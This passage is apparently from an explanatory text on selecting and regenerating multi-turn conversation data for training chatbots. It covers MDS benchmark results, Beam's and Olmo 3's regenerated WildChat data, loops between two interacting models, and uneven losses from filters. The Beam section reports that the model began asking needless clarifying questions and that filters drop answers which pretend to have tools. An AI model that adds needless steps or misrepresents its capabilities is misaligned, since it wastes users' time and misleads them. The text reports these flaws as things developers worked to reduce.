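The first fraction rewards an answer for staying with the user's subject, and the second for adding something new. Suppose an answer about descaling names a kettle, lemon juice, citric acid and limescale. The user has mentioned the kettle and lemon juice, and the assistant's earlier answers named only the kettle. Two of the four entities come from the user and three are new to the assistant's answers, so the score is 2/4 + 3/4 = 1.25. MDS averages these scores over the conversation and takes the highest-ranked conversations from each bin, in proportion to the bin's original size.

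The entity score is a crude measure of quality. An answer that wanders off to entirely new subjects scores 1 (0 + 1), and so does one that repeats an earlier answer and names only things the user mentioned (1 + 0). MDS should penalise both, yet they score only slightly less than the useful answer about limescale. "Yes, ten minutes is enough" may be exactly what the user needs, but it scores zero if the scoring model finds no entities in it. The form rating can't reflect that the assistant has forgotten an instruction from three turns earlier, because the scoring model sees only one question and answer at a time.

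An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that entity-based scores depend little on the order of turns in a conversation. They swapped neighbouring turns in the selected conversations and calculated a closely related score, which combines reuse of earlier entities with the introduction of new ones. The score fell only from 0.599 to 0.596 overall, and from 0.614 to 0.602 in the fifth of conversations that relied most on earlier turns.

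### How much MDS improves a model

Li and colleagues used MDS to select 10,000 of the 54,456 ChatGPT-generated conversations in Baize, then tuned two finished chatbots, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, on them. They compared MDS with nine alternatives: no tuning, all of Baize, 10,000 random conversations, three methods designed for single answers, and three that score whole conversations. They evaluated each model on three multi-turn tests, with four measures per test. MDS had an average rank of 1.25 on both models, and no alternative averaged better than 4.58 on either.

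Many of the leads are small, which the ranks do not show. On MT-Eval, the tuned Llama scored 8.16 out of ten with MDS and 8.09 with all of Baize. The table gives G-Eval scores, another of the four measures, in which GPT-4o rates qualities such as coherence and naturalness.

| Model and tuning data | MT-Eval | ConsistentChat | TopDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 7.44 | 6.73 | 6.68 |
| Llama, all of Baize | 7.41 | 7.20 | 6.20 |
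| Llama, random 10,000 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 6.20 |
| Llama, MDS 10,000 | 7.52 | 7.26 | 6.48 |
| Qwen, none | 7.90 | 7.11 | 8.25 |
| Qwen, all of Baize | 8.08 | 7.96 | 7.54 |
| Qwen, random 10,000 | 8.05 | 7.98 | 7.52 |
| Qwen, MDS 10,000 | 8.26 | 8.04 | 7.70 |

A random sample did about as well as the full dataset, so the other four fifths of Baize added almost nothing on this measure. MDS beat the random sample in all six comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.28 points. On TopDial, which tests task-oriented conversations, both models did best with no tuning. Tuning on all of Baize lowered their scores, and MDS recovered more than half of the loss for Llama but less than a quarter for Qwen.

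The number of bins also affected the results. When Li and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with 100, 500, 1,500 and 2,000 bins, the G-Eval score on MT-Eval was between 7.44 and 7.48 each time. The untuned model scored 7.44 and the best alternative 7.48. Only the default of 1,000 bins beat the best alternative, scoring 7.52. On TopDial, the entity-matching score was 0.145 with either 500 bins or none, and 0.173 with 1,000. The scores do not rise or fall smoothly with the number of bins, so some of the differences are probably chance. If the researchers chose 1,000 after seeing these results, the main comparison is too favourable to MDS.

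The measures used to evaluate MDS partly overlap with the method. GPT-4o provides two of them directly and extracts the entities for a third, which counts how many entities a model's answer shares with a reference answer. MDS also selects conversations by their entities, and the fourth measure uses the same small language model that MDS uses for clustering. When Li and colleagues had a Qwen model judge the answers instead, it agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of pairwise preferences. This is some reassurance about the choice of judge, though the two models could share a bias.

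Comparing the MDS selection with a random sample nearly tests whether flawed dialogues do harm, because both contain 10,000 conversations. But MDS tends to keep longer conversations, and each turn becomes a separate training example, so some of its advantage could come from more turns rather than better ones.

Baize also has relatively few of the flaws that MDS is meant to remove. GPT-4o found no notable error in about 87% of the conversations that MDS selected and an alternative method did not, compared with 77% to 83% for the reverse. Topic drift was less common in the conversations that only MDS selected, but repetition was rare in both groups, at 3% or less. MDS might help more with a service log full of templates and abandoned conversations, but Li and colleagues did not test it on one. They did test it on 66,948 banking conversations, where it scored 6.72 on G-Eval, compared with 6.58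 for all the data and 6.42 for a random sample.

I think the results modestly support dialogue-level selection. MDS consistently beat random selection, but the experiments don't establish that its particular combination of bins and entity scores is the reason.

### Keeping the requests and replacing the answers

A developer can keep the users' requests from a log and regenerate everything else, instead of searching the log for good conversations. Olmo 3's developers generated new answers with DeepSeek R1. The company Reflection also replaced the later user messages when it built Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters.

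*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes generating conversations from heavily filtered WildChat requests, with at most three identical prompts allowed from each cluster of similar ones so that templates don't dominate. One model plays the user while another answers, for 1 to 32 turns. The developers cut each conversation at the first answer that repeats an earlier one word for word, or at a follow-up message that a judge considers unnecessary. They also remove answers in which the model reveals hidden instructions without reason, guesses at current events, or pretends to have a tool it lacks.

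The resulting conversations make up 15.1% of the examples and 24.5% of the tokens in one of Beam's instruction-tuning mixtures. The developers trained a teacher model for conversation and safety on this mixture, and later combined its behaviour with that of a second teacher for technical tasks.

Replacing the answers in old logs removes GPT-3.5's errors, its disclaimers and the explicit stories it wrote in 2023. But if a developer replaces only the answers, the real user's next message may no longer make sense. For example, "Use the second one" refers to a list that the new answer might not contain. Beam's simulated user responds to the new answers, so the conversation stays coherent.

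The first requests still come from WildChat's unusual users, and Suh and Chang's classifier could identify a dataset fairly well from the first message alone. Private details left in a request can reappear in a new answer. The developer also loses what real people wrote next, including their complaints and changes of mind.

Replacing a dataset's answers also introduces the habits of the model that writes the new ones. *Olmo 3* describes filters for Chinese political values and excessive Chinese characters in the generated reasoning. These flaws probably came from the Chinese models that wrote the new answers, since WildChat's original replies came from OpenAI's models.

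Some of Beam's training tasks required the assistant to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by adding two penalties to the reinforcement learning reward, one for needless additions such as follow-up questions and one for asking for clarification when the model should have answered.

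The same report includes a formula for how a habit from instruction tuning develops in later reinforcement learning. If a share $\pi$ of a model's answers has the habit, and $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, then approximately

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is how much more reward answers with the habit receive than answers without it, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that the developers estimate from one training run. The habit spreads if $g$ is positive and stays as common as instruction tuning left it if $g$ is zero.

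By this formula, cleaning can help even when the later reward favours a flaw. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.21 for a habit in 30% of answers and about 0.01 for one in 1%, so the rarer habit initially grows about 21 times more slowly on this scale. The same factor makes a rare flaw slow to disappear when the reward discourages it. The developers used such predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting and over-reliance on templates.

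### When two models talk to each other

Conversations generated by two models need checking for repetition because the models can get stuck in a loop. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B reply to each other for 25 turns in 50 conversations, each starting from a different sentence. The models fell into a loop in 35 of them. One conversation began with railway stations at night and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, including the grocery store and the cinema.

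The rate for current chatbots is probably much lower. Both models were pretrained versions without instruction tuning, and their messages were limited to 50 tokens. Each model received only the other's latest message, so it had little chance of detecting that the conversation was repeating. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing what a loop looks like than for estimating how often loops occur in modern training data.

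Maiti and colleagues detected loops automatically by comparing the meaning of consecutive messages. Their program marked a conversation as stuck if the distance in meaning stayed below a threshold for three messages in a row. This can catch a loop in which the wording keeps changing slightly, which Beam's rule would miss because it requires exact repetition. However, Beam's rule is less likely to cut a conversation in which a user is making small changes to one text.

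### What filters remove by mistake

Every filter discards some good conversations, and the losses can be uneven. In AlpaGasus, filtering by ChatGPT's ratings removed 82% of Alpaca's examples overall but 88% of those about programming, leaving 85 out of 718. Nobody had told ChatGPT to remove programming examples, and the researchers found the imbalance only when they looked for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why their 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage over the original Alpaca model on a set of programming requests, although it matched or beat the original on 22 of 29 skills. The explanation is uncertain, because the same model scored slightly higher than the original on the programming benchmark HumanEval, 12.20 compared with 11.69.

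Filtering can also remove good conversations in languages other than English. Beam's developers removed generated conversations with non-English text in the reasoning or the answer, because they intended the model mainly for English. Applied strictly, this rule also removes conversations in which an English speaker asks for a translation into Spanish. Olmo 3's limit on Chinese characters makes sense for reasoning that switches language for no reason, but it could remove a good answer to someone who wrote in Chinese. Ai2 partly compensated by adding about 100,000 multilingual examples from Aya to each of its two mixtures, but these don't restore the requests that WildChat's users wrote in other languages.

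A classifier can cause such losses by accident, and its overall accuracy may hide the problem. Suppose that 5% of a million replies are harmful, and that a classifier finds 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 45,000 harmful replies and 47,500 harmless ones. The share of harmful replies falls from 5% to about 0.55%, which may justify the losses, but more than half of the removed replies were harmless.

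Now suppose that 1% of the replies are in a language the classifier handles badly, and that it flags 30% of the harmless replies in that language. That language loses 2,850 of its 9,500 harmless replies, six times as many as it would at the normal rate. The false alarm rate across the whole dataset rises only from 5% to 5.25%, so a developer would have to check each language separately to notice the problem.

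Adding a second classifier is not an easy solution. In WildChat, Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier often flagged different messages. Removing everything that either one flags catches more harmful text but combines their false alarms, while removing only what both flag reduces false alarms but misses more harmful text. A developer can avoid some wrongful deletions by having people read a sample of the rejected conversations, sorted by language and subject, before deleting the rest.
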